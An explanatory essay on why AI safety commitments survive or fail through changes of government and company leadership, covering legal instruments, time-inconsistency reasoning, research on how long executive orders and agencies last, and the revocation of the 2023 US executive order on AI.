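# Keeping AI safety commitments intact through changes of leadership and government

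## What a safety commitment is and why new leaders can undo it

A safety commitment is a stated promise by a company or government to do or not do something in order to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. AI developers and governments have made many such commitments, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, share the results, and withhold a model if it exceeds some threshold. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. President Joe Biden put some duties of this kind into an executive order in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. If Congress had passed the same duties as a statute, Trump would have needed the House and the Senate to vote to repeal them.

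Whether a commitment outlasts the person who made it depends largely on its form. Four facts describe how durable a commitment is: who can change it, by what procedure, how long the change takes, and how much of the substance remains afterwards.

### The instruments and who can change them

The table lists the instruments roughly from easiest to hardest to change. It describes US law because the leading developers are American, and Delaware law for companies because so many incorporate there.

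| Instrument | Who can change it | Procedure | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | A new statement, or silence | Usually nobody in court, unless the pledge misled customers or investors |
| Company policy | Management, sometimes with the board | Publication of a new version | As for a pledge, unless a statute makes the policy binding |
| Executive order | The sitting president; often Congress too | A new order | The president, through control of officials; outsiders can rarely force compliance |
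| Contract | The parties together | A signed amendment | The other party |
| Agency | Congress, or a department head if no statute created it | An act of Congress, or an internal reorganisation | Anyone with a concrete injury, if officials break the agency's statute |
| Corporate charter | Board and stockholders | A board resolution, then a stockholder vote | Stockholders, within limits; for a charity, a state attorney general |
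| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president or governor | A new statute | Whoever the statute names, often a regulator or attorney general |
| Treaty | All parties for its terms; in practice the president for US membership | An agreed amendment, or notice of withdrawal | Other governments; US courts have mostly stayed out |

The first two rows are voluntary commitments, which no law requires and which whoever made them can withdraw. A well-known example is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which AI companies agreed with the Biden administration in 2023. It contains eight undertakings but sets no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for leaving. The companies stated only that they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

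Company policies are more detailed. The important kind here is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report found that most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

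An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president, and it does not lapse when that president leaves. But *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a successor can normally revoke it at once, without consulting the other branches. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within a month of taking office. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia.

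Changing a contract requires the other party's consent. If a developer promises a government early access to its models in a contract, and not merely in a press release, the government can sue if the developer breaks that promise. This protection is often short-lived, because contracts expire and US agencies usually keep a right to end theirs for convenience.

The executive branch may not abolish an agency that Congress created by statute, but a department head can usually reorganise away an office that an earlier head created under general management powers. The two kinds can look identical from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes Richard Nixon's attempt in 1973 to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. He requested no money for it in the next budget, and its head told grant recipients to start winding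 down, although Congress had required the grant programmes to run until June 1975. A federal court stopped the closure and held that a budget request could not override the statute. Presidents once had a faster route, a power to submit reorganisation plans to Congress. The Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* lists that power as inoperative, with a bill to renew it before the Senate since February 2025.

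A charter is a company's founding legal documents, which set its purpose, its governing bodies and how either can change. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board must first adopt a resolution proposing the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, as Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, points out. Three details matter for AI companies:

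- If an amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class gets its own vote, so a founder or trust that holds such a class can block it.
- If the charter demands a supermajority for some decision, only the same supermajority can remove the demand.
- In a corporation without stock, the form many nonprofits take, a majority of the board can amend the charter alone, unless the charter gives members a vote.

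The last of these makes a nonprofit's charter easier to change, in theory, than an ordinary company's. Whether the nonprofit's charter does change then depends on who sits on the board.

Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. This is a weaker check than the name suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct, but they owe those people no legally enforceable duty. Directors meet their duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, which is about $2 billion of stock at a private company worth $100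 billion. Once the company lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only later legislation, a superior law or a court can undo it. Federal law, for example, can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Statutes last largely because many people must agree to change them. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A pledge has one veto player, and in practice so does an executive order. A federal statute has three, the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both chambers can overrule the president. In his book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows or as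 their views move further apart. Three veto players controlled by one disciplined party may therefore protect a statute hardly better than one would.

Treaties fit awkwardly at the bottom of the table because they are hard to make and rewrite but can be easy to leave. Making one takes the president and two-thirds of the senators present, and rewriting one also takes the agreement of the other countries. The Constitution has no rule for withdrawal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how withdrawal by the president alone became the norm over the twentieth century. A treaty can thus be easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress, but it is unclear whether that ban would hold. The Justice Department had argued in 2020 that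 the president alone has the power to withdraw. That year the first Trump administration gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a 2019 statute required. Anyone who sues over a withdrawal must show a personal injury, and courts have often found that even members of Congress cannot.

### Why a promise gets harder to keep

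Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The classic paper on the subject, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), includes the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. People know that the government will protect any houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building would have avoided the problem.

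An AI company can get into the same position. Suppose it promises to pause any model that crosses a danger threshold until safeguards are ready. The figures below are illustrative and are in millions of dollars.

When the company makes the promise, a pause would cost it 10, because its product earns little, and would save it 30 in expected losses from an accident, so pausing would be worthwhile. Being believed also earns the company 90 over the next two years, as regulators hold off, cautious customers sign up, and researchers who worry about safety take jobs there. Then a model crosses the threshold. A pause now costs 100, because revenue has grown and a rival is close behind, but still saves only 30, for a net loss of 70. Even if the company pauses, the 90 it gained less the 70 it loses leaves it 20 ahead of a company that promised nothing and never paused. But it already has the 90 by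 then, so all it has left to decide is whether to pause and lose 70.

What holds the company back is the price of breaking its word. Say that price is 80 under the founder who made the promise in public. Since 80 is more than 70, the founder pauses. A successor never gave that word, can describe the promise as a predecessor's mistake, and may have got the job in order to change course. If the price for the successor is 40, the successor carries on. Put generally, a leader pauses as long as

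cost of the pause < accident losses avoided + price of breaking the promise.

The founder's limit is 30 + 80 = 110 and the successor's is 30 + 40 = 70. Both keep the promise if a pause costs less than 70, and neither does if it costs more than 110. Between 70 and 110, the founder keeps the promise and the successor breaks it. If the successor also doubts the danger and puts the avoided losses at 5 instead of 30, the successor's limit falls to 5 + 40 = 45.

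Kydland and Prescott's mathematics isolates the step where things go wrong. Write x₁ and x₂ for what other people do in periods one and two, π₂ for the policymaker's later decision, and S for the result that everyone wants to maximise. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. The best plan made in advance satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

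The last term is the effect of the later decision on what people did earlier because they expected it. By period two, x₁ has already happened, so a policymaker who does what is best from then on drops that term. In the company's case, the dropped term is the 90. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later decision-makers consider how expectations of their choices affected earlier behavior. The problem arises without short-sightedness or bad faith, since they assume a fixed, shared objective.

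A change of leader makes this worse. It reduces the losses from breaking the promise, as described above. It can also reduce the 90, because regulators and employees who expect a less committed successor will trust the promise less from the start. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration alters people's expectations immediately. The harder instruments in the table affect the other side of the inequality. A statute adds fines to the losses from a breach, and a charter may remove the chief executive's power to make the decision.

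The figure of 30 covers only the company's own losses. The public could lose far more in an accident, so a company that relies on this calculation will sometimes carry on when a pause would be well worth it for everyone else.

### Revocation, weakening and justified revision

Revocation is the formal, announced withdrawal of a commitment. It is easy to see because it leaves a date and a document. Weakening keeps the commitment in name but reduces its terms, money, staff or disclosure, and it often needs agreement from fewer of the people or bodies that could block it. The US Agency for International Development is an example from outside AI. On 20 January 2025 an executive order paused nearly all foreign assistance for 90 days. On 3 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* (2025), officials told the agency's staff not to come to headquarters,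 amid reports that senior leaders had lost their jobs. Congress had not repealed the agency's legal basis, so checking only whether that basis survived would have missed most of what happened in those two weeks.

Some changes to safety commitments are not blameworthy. Early commitments rest on guesses about which abilities are dangerous and which tests detect them, and some of those guesses will be wrong. A commitment that nobody can revise will eventually require something pointless or miss an unforeseen danger. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a study of political institutions, reports that much of the literature treats the capacity to sustain a policy and the capacity to adapt it as conflicting aims, and that having fewer veto players is thought to make adaptation easier.

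The pause example suggests a rough test for telling a justified revision from a weakening, based on which number changed. If new safeguards cut the expected harm, so that a pause now prevents very little, lifting it is a justified revision. If the harm is the same and only the cost of pausing has risen from 10 to 100, the company has learned nothing new about the danger, and the change is a weakening however the company words it. Competition makes the test harder to apply, because a company may argue that its rivals will build the same model anyway, so its own pause costs more and protects the public less. That argument can be true, but every competitor can make it at the same time, and the people who make it usually gain if it is accepted.

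A commitment can also fail under the leader who made it. In his first week as president, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open when he left office eight years later, and it remained open in 2024. In the company example, the founder would abandon a pause that costs 150, just as the successor would. A change of leader explains a broken commitment only if the old leader would have kept it in the same circumstances, and people can seldom observe whether that is true.

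## What research on past changes of government and management found

Researchers can get some idea of how much a change of leader matters by comparing many cases. If presidents revoke executive orders issued by the other party's presidents more often than those issued by their own, the change of party probably explains some of the difference. Political scientists have made such comparisons for executive orders, agencies, spending programmes and laws. There is less research on companies, and it is harder to interpret.

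### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied the executive orders that US presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something lasts. She tested factors fixed when a president signed the order, such as whether the other party controlled Congress, and factors that changed from year to year, such as the political distance between the president who signed it and the one in office. Both kinds affected how long orders lasted. Orders from periods of conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes this to higher quality and wider consensus.

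*Between Two Fires*, a follow-up study, found that presidents later revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. Some orders fall into more than one group, so about half changed in some way. Most amendments were small, and fewer than 1% essentially rewrote an order. New presidents tend to act early. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in his. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them.

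The statistics behind these findings are less reliable than they first appear. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rebuilt Thrower's dataset and found that it credited 65 revocations to the wrong president and that a single order accounted for about 23% of the revocations. Ronald Reagan signed that order in 1986 to revoke more than 360 old orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive. When Lowande and Poznansky added or removed control variables, most of the estimated effects shrank, disappeared or changed sign, and the effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust.

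An analysis of about 6,500 executive orders up to January 2021 found that, on average, presidents revoked 11% of orders in the presidential term after the one in which they were signed. If the president in that next term came from the other party, this added about 4.5 percentage points. A change of party therefore raises the risk considerably, but presidents of the same party also revoke orders.

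### Hazard rates, and two forecasts from the same number

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, which is the probability that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until the start of that period. If the hazard rate in year t is h(t), the share that survives n years is

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

Donald Trump signed 220 executive orders in his first term. By the time Joe Biden left office in January 2025, a president had revoked 72 of them (33%). If all 220 were in force when Biden took over, and the yearly risk of revocation, h, was the same throughout his four years, then (1 − h)⁴ = 148/220, which gives h = 9.4%.

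The same 72 revocations also fit a different account, in which orders are at risk only when the other party takes office. On this account, a third of them are revoked as soon as a Democrat replaces a Republican, and none are revoked otherwise. The two accounts agree about January 2025 but differ on most other points.

| Date | Orders left if the risk is 9.4% every year | Orders left if the risk comes only when a Democrat takes over |
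|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 199 | 148 |
| January 2025 | 148 | 148 |
| January 2029, before the inauguration | 100 | 148 |
| January 2033, before the inauguration | 67 | 148 if a Republican wins in 2028, 100 if a Democrat does |

The evidence points to a mixture, with some risk to a commitment every year and a jump after a change of party. Thrower also notes in a Fulcrum essay, *Trump's executive orders can make change*, that recent presidents revoke orders especially in their first year. Compared with a risk that comes only with elections, a constant risk is better at the start for anyone who relies on a commitment, but it is worse in the long run and gives no warning. People can see an election approaching and finish what they can before it.

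Both forecasts simplify a lot. Trump revoked five of the 72 orders himself, and Biden spread his revocations over four years, though most came in 2021. Some of the 220 orders, such as those that closed federal offices on Christmas Eve, had nothing left to revoke. A returning president can sign an old order again. The count also gives every order equal weight, although one may matter more than fifty others.

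The forecasts also assume that every order faces the same risk. Suppose instead that half of the 220 were contentious, with a 60% chance of revocation under a hostile president, and half were routine, with a 5% chance. A first hostile president would revoke about 66 contentious orders and 5 or 6 routine ones, which again makes 72. That leaves 44 contentious orders and about 104 routine ones. A second hostile president with the same attitudes would then revoke only 21% of what was left. The rate would be lower because most of the contentious orders had already gone, not because any order had become safer. A low average risk among old policies is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a new and disputed one.

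### Agencies, programmes and laws

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used official records to follow 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had gone by the end of that period. That is 59%, the share given in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman had counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, which seemed to confirm the common belief that government agencies last forever. But he looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those dates.

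Lewis's records cover 6,550 agency-years, one for each year that an agency existed. They include 251 terminations, an average of about 3.8% a year. At that rate, half of a group of agencies would be gone in 18 years. Lewis concluded that political turnover was one of the main causes. He measured turnover by whether the House of Representatives or the White House had changed party since the agency's creation, and he controlled for unemployment, war, the agency's size and whether a statute had created it.

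Some of an agency's work often continues after the agency is terminated. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and function together, even if its staff carried on with some of the old work. He did not count a simple change of name or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. His dataset records both the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Bureau of Mines as terminated. In 1995 Congress abolished the Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The new Republican majority also closed the Bureau of Mines, and most of its functions ended.

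Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers also tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those that attracted a lot of press attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, so an agency cannot count on good work to protect it from a new minister who wants to make a mark.

Programmes can change even when the agency that runs them stays in place. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced what Congress did to federal programmes after creating them. It found that closures and restructurings were common and that budgets changed substantially. Congress was most likely to end, transform or cut a programme when the party make-up of Congress differed greatly from what it had been when the programme was passed. The data covered 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according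 to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, which also reports a spike in programme closures in Reagan's first year. Like the data on executive orders, these data give a small grant scheme the same weight as a very large one.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He said that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, the chance is 34 to 40%. The risk may be high in the early years because opponents remember the fight and few people yet depend on the programme. It may also only look high because the weakest programmes end first, as the contentious orders did in the example above.

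Statutes last longer than orders, but Congress also rewrites them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan tracked when Congress amended major US laws. They argued that amendment is more likely for complex laws, whose effects are harder for legislators to predict, and for laws passed over strong opposition, which a later majority is more likely to want to reopen. GWIPP's *Collaborative Research* (2010) outlines a related project, led by Maltzman, on whether Congress can choose tactics at the outset that help a law survive. Because an amendment may gut a law or repair it, a count of amendments doesn't show how well laws survived.

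### Building things that opponents cannot easily undo

*The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (Terry Moe, 1989) argues that politicians design government agencies knowing that they will eventually lose power. If a group that has just won control gave its new agency wide freedom and directed it informally, its opponents would inherit the same freedom after the next election. So the group writes detailed duties and deadlines into law, demands professional staff, and distances the agency from the president, for example by placing it under commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss at will. These protections also limit the group's own control and make the agency clumsier, but the group accepts this because its opponents will find the agency harder to redirect.

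The opponents usually have enough votes to help design the agency, and they have no reason to want it to work well, so they ask for appeals, reviews and divided authority. When Congress created a workplace safety regime in 1970, it gave rule-making and inspection to the Labor Department, appeals to a separate commission, and research to an institute in another department. Moe argues that this kind of structure results from the bargain between the two sides. An agency may therefore be slow and badly organised because of concessions its opponents won when it was founded.

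Lewis's findings put part of this theory in doubt. If new majorities close agencies as often as he found in 2002, elaborate protections may achieve very little, as he pointed out. But when Lewis (2004) tested this directly in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, he found that agencies insulated from presidential control do last longer than others. He presented this as a problem for presidents, since the agencies that accumulate over time are the ones they can direct least. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the insulation, because a coalition strong enough to win such protections in Congress may be strong enough to defend the agency without them.

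Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) emphasises what people do after a reform passes more than the reform's legal structure. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, airlines reorganised their routes around hubs, new companies entered the market, and the board that had set fares closed in 1985. By then, a return to the old system would have hurt many firms that had spent heavily on the new one. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and paid for this by removing special exemptions, but later Congresses put many of them back. Few businesses depended on the exemptions staying repealed, and every industry that wanted an exemption had a reason to lobby for it.

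Some policies survive because their results are physically hard to reverse. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that release, move or designate government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In one of their examples, Obama in 2015 recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other surplus military equipment that the federal government had lent to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, which would count as a complete reversal in a tally of revocations. But the revocation made no practical difference to what the police had, because the Defense Department had already scrapped much of the equipment.

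### New chief executives

A change of chief executive is harder to interpret than a change of president, because a company has no opposition party to take over. Boards choose chief executives, and a board that has decided to spend less on social causes will look for someone who agrees. *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2019) compared ratings of companies' social and environmental records under different chief executives, and found that differences between individual executives accounted for more than half of the variation. This suggests that a company's social commitments depend heavily on who is in charge, though some of the difference may reflect what the board wanted when it chose that person.

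Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tried to separate the two explanations in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). After departures unrelated to the company's direction, such as deaths and ordinary retirements, company policies changed no more than they usually do from year to year. Large changes followed departures that boards had probably brought about. The study covers financial policies such as investment and borrowing, so applying it to safety or the environment is a guess, though a reasonable one. The results imply that the reason for a succession matters more than the succession itself, since a successor hired to change course will do so, while one who takes over after a retirement may leave most things alone.

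In 2019, under chief executive Alan Jope, the consumer goods company Unilever pledged to halve its use of new plastic by 2025. Hein Schumacher replaced Jope in July 2023, and in April 2024 the company announced a weaker goal, a cut of about 30% by 2026. Because the original goal was a pledge and not a contract, Unilever could change it without anyone else's consent.

In 2000, Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, for $326 million. The founders feared that a large owner would drop the campaigns, so the merger agreement created an independent board for the subsidiary. Unilever could fill only a minority of the seats, and the other directors chose their own successors. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and it could appoint the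 chief executive after consulting the board.

For two decades the arrangement produced little open conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever came under political pressure and lost some American public investors, and in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who continued the sales. Ben & Jerry's board considered the decision to stop sales part of the social mission, while Unilever considered the sale of the business an operational matter. Both claims were plausible because the agreement divided authority by subject and the dispute involved both.

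Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022, and also accused Unilever of freezing its directors' pay. In August a federal judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December. Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from making statements about Gaza, and in March 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed its chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the social mission. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in September 2025 and said the promised independence was gone. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a separate company, Magnum, which announced term limits that would force out the chair of Ben & Jerry's board.

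The contract did much more than the plastic pledge. It lasted through several chief executives, gave the mission's defenders a right to sue, and forced Unilever to negotiate. But Unilever could weaken it without amending it. Unilever controlled the money, appointed the chief executive and owned the business, and it used its undisputed powers in areas that overlapped with the board's. A court could compensate the board later, but it did not stop the sale in time. Such a dispute is also hard to judge from outside, since some of Unilever's shareholders thought the board had gone well beyond any mission they had agreed to fund.

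### When the procedures survive and the purpose does not

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes how an oversight system that survives a change of government could help a later government escape oversight. The paper covers governments' own use of AI to make administrative decisions. Officials must be able to defend these decisions in law, so they build fixed criteria, standard reasons and records around the AI system. These make open abuse easier to catch, but a later government, which controls the system from inside, can also learn from them exactly which decisions will pass review.

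In the model, every possible action is clearly permissible, clearly impermissible or contested. A review procedure marks each action as "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the line between the two the alignment surface, a term unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. A bad-faith government drafts a contested action, sees whether the review flags it, revises it and tries again. If the review is consistent, the government learns something from each attempt that it can use in the next. In an ordinary bureaucracy, the government would have to persuade many officials to go along, and any of them might refuse or talk to the press.

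Write x for how much of the administration runs through the system, s for how standardised the review is (from 0 to 1), and r for safeguards. The probability that the government finds a harmful action that passes is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀(r) + η(r)·x·s)),

where μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without any standard system and η measures how much scale and standardisation add. If F₀ is the probability that open abuse succeeds, the total probability that democratic checks fail under such a government is

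F = 1 − (1 − F₀)·exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s)).

More standardisation lowers F₀ but raises the other term. Peterson assumes that the first effect weakens as standardisation grows, since the early rules catch the most blatant violations. At some point the balance can therefore tip. Further standardisation increases the total risk when

(1 − F₀)·η·x > −∂F₀/∂s.

With the invented values x = 1, μ₀ = 0.05, η = 0.3 and F₀ = 0.4(1 − s)², the risk of failure is 43% with no standardisation (s = 0). It falls to a minimum of about 26% at s = 0.64, then rises to 30% at s = 1. Safeguards that halve η would reduce the risk at s = 1 to 18%. Peterson suggests three kinds of safeguard: limiting how many versions of an action officials can submit, keeping the people who review actions separate from those who carry them out, and giving courts or other bodies a fast way to reverse an action that should not have passed.

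He also argues that a temporary push to automate can leave lasting exposure. A later government acting in good faith will repair some of the system, but it may stop early because rebuilding is expensive and the public relies on the service.

Peterson did not test any of this on data, and the tipping point depends on his assumptions. He accepts that clearer rules could remove the effect by shrinking the contested area until there is little left to exploit. He does not apply his model to the oversight of AI companies, but doing so is a short step. Under new leadership, a government office with the power to demand test results from developers and fixed criteria for objecting to an AI model could learn to delay models from companies it dislikes while following every rule.

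### What this predicts for AI commitments

Nearly all AI safety commitments are less than ten years old, so they are still at the age when programmes are most at risk. Many are also contentious, so the average rates above are too optimistic for them. If past patterns hold, an executive order on AI safety is most likely to be revoked in the first year after the other party wins, with a chance well above one in three. The parts that officials have already completed, such as published guidance and trained staff, should outlast ongoing requirements on companies or agencies.

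New governments will probably rename or redirect AI agencies more often than they close them, and good technical work will probably protect an agency less than its staff expect. Establishing the agency by statute should help protect it, but the law will probably contain compromises written in by opponents. If a government keeps detailed procedures for overseeing AI, it is still important to check what it now uses them for.

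For companies, the research predicts that the largest changes will come when a board or owner replaces a leader to change the company's direction, and that ordinary successions will matter less. Contracts and special boards should slow a determined owner but not stop it, especially where the owner controls the budget and appoints the chief executive. Commitments should last longer if customers, insurers or regulators have spent money on the assumption that they will continue.

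The cases could also show that leadership matters less than these studies suggest. If companies that kept the same leaders weakened their commitments as often and as far as companies with new leaders, the growing burden of keeping those commitments would be a better explanation than the change of leader.

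## The 2023 US executive order on AI, its revocation and what replaced it

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Research on executive orders would predict roughly that outcome for a contentious order after a change of party. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order inviting developers to show their most powerful models to the government before release, which the research would not have predicted.

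### What the 2023 order required

Most of Order 14110 consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 was the part that reached AI developers directly. It told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to keep the government informed about:

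- training runs under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the Commerce Department, was to publish guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order's text mentions only results, so a company that had tested nothing could arguably have reported nothing, though the law firm Covington (2023) read the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting.

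The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report their clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Commerce could change these figures. Covington expected that the duties would not apply to most AI systems.

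A president can instruct federal officials but cannot create duties for private companies on his own authority, and Congress had passed no law that required AI developers to report anything. Biden therefore used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. He based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence, which also lets the government demand information from companies. He used emergency economic powers for a separate set of rules, which would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. His message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied these rules to a continuing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

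The two laws behind the order gave it legal force but did not make it more durable. They allow a president to act without requiring it, so Trump could end the order's duties without changing either law.

Even while in force, section 4.2 only required companies to give the government information. They did not have to hand over a model, wait for an answer or get permission to release it.

### How Trump revoked it

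Trump revoked the 2023 order with one line in a long list in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons he gave there concern matters such as diversity programmes and border policy. According to a later Trump order, it rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump did not need anyone else's agreement, and there was no notice period.

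Revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies, but it did not automatically cancel what the agencies had already done. A published guide remains available, and a budget-office memorandum stays in force until the office replaces it. Trump addressed the agencies' earlier actions on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever might conflict with a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules permitted, so a requirement could stop applying in practice well before it was formally repealed.

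The review judged Biden's measures by their content, and any that were compatible with the new policy could stay. Trump did not require the advisers to publish their findings.

### What happened to each part

| Part of Order 14110 | Position in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | A pilot survey and a proposed rule, but no final rule | Ended with the order |
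| Technical guidance from NIST | Main guides published in July 2024, others still in draft | Published guides stayed available |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | In post | Kept in April 2025 |
| Budget-office rules on government use of AI | In force since March 2024 | Rewritten in April 2025, with most safeguards kept |

The reporting duty mattered most for frontier models, but it was the least finished part of the order. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Repealing a finished rule would normally have required public rulemaking, but the department had not finished it, so Trump's officials had little to repeal. The department had not finished the cloud rules either, though the duty to identify foreign customers also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, on the last full day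 of his first term.

The technical guidance fared better because NIST had completed much of it. In July 2024 it published a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and another on secure software development. Companies could keep using both regardless of what happened to the order. But NIST could still change the underlying framework, and in July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI action plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

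The Office of Management and Budget sets rules for the government's own use of AI, for example in deciding who gets a benefit. Under Biden, its memorandum M-24-10 required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, test systems that could affect people's rights or safety, assess their impact and monitor them in use. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise this memorandum and a companion on buying AI, and it issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

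The new memorandum on use, M-25-21, merged the categories of rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI". It kept the chief AI officers, testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a route for appeals. It weakened the rules by dropping Biden's specific duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out in favour of a human decision, and by moving the deadline for the minimum safeguards back to April 2026. Still, much more of the substance survived here than in the rules for developers, even though Trump had called the whole order dangerous.

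The difference probably has several causes. Agencies had already appointed people and written procedures, and a government that wanted to use more AI had its own reasons to want the systems to work. Safeguards on federal use put little burden on AI companies, so few of them had reason to lobby against the rules. Congress had also required some rules of this kind.

### Why Trump's 2020 order outlasted Biden

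By comparison, Biden left in place Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which set out principles for federal use of AI and required agencies to list their uses in public inventories.

Support in statute seems an obvious explanation for why Trump's Order 13960 was not revoked. In December 2020 Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which ordered the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance on federal use of AI within 270 days. Two years later the Advancing American AI Act required agencies to keep the kind of inventories that the order had required. After that, revoking the order would have achieved little, because the law would still have required the inventories.

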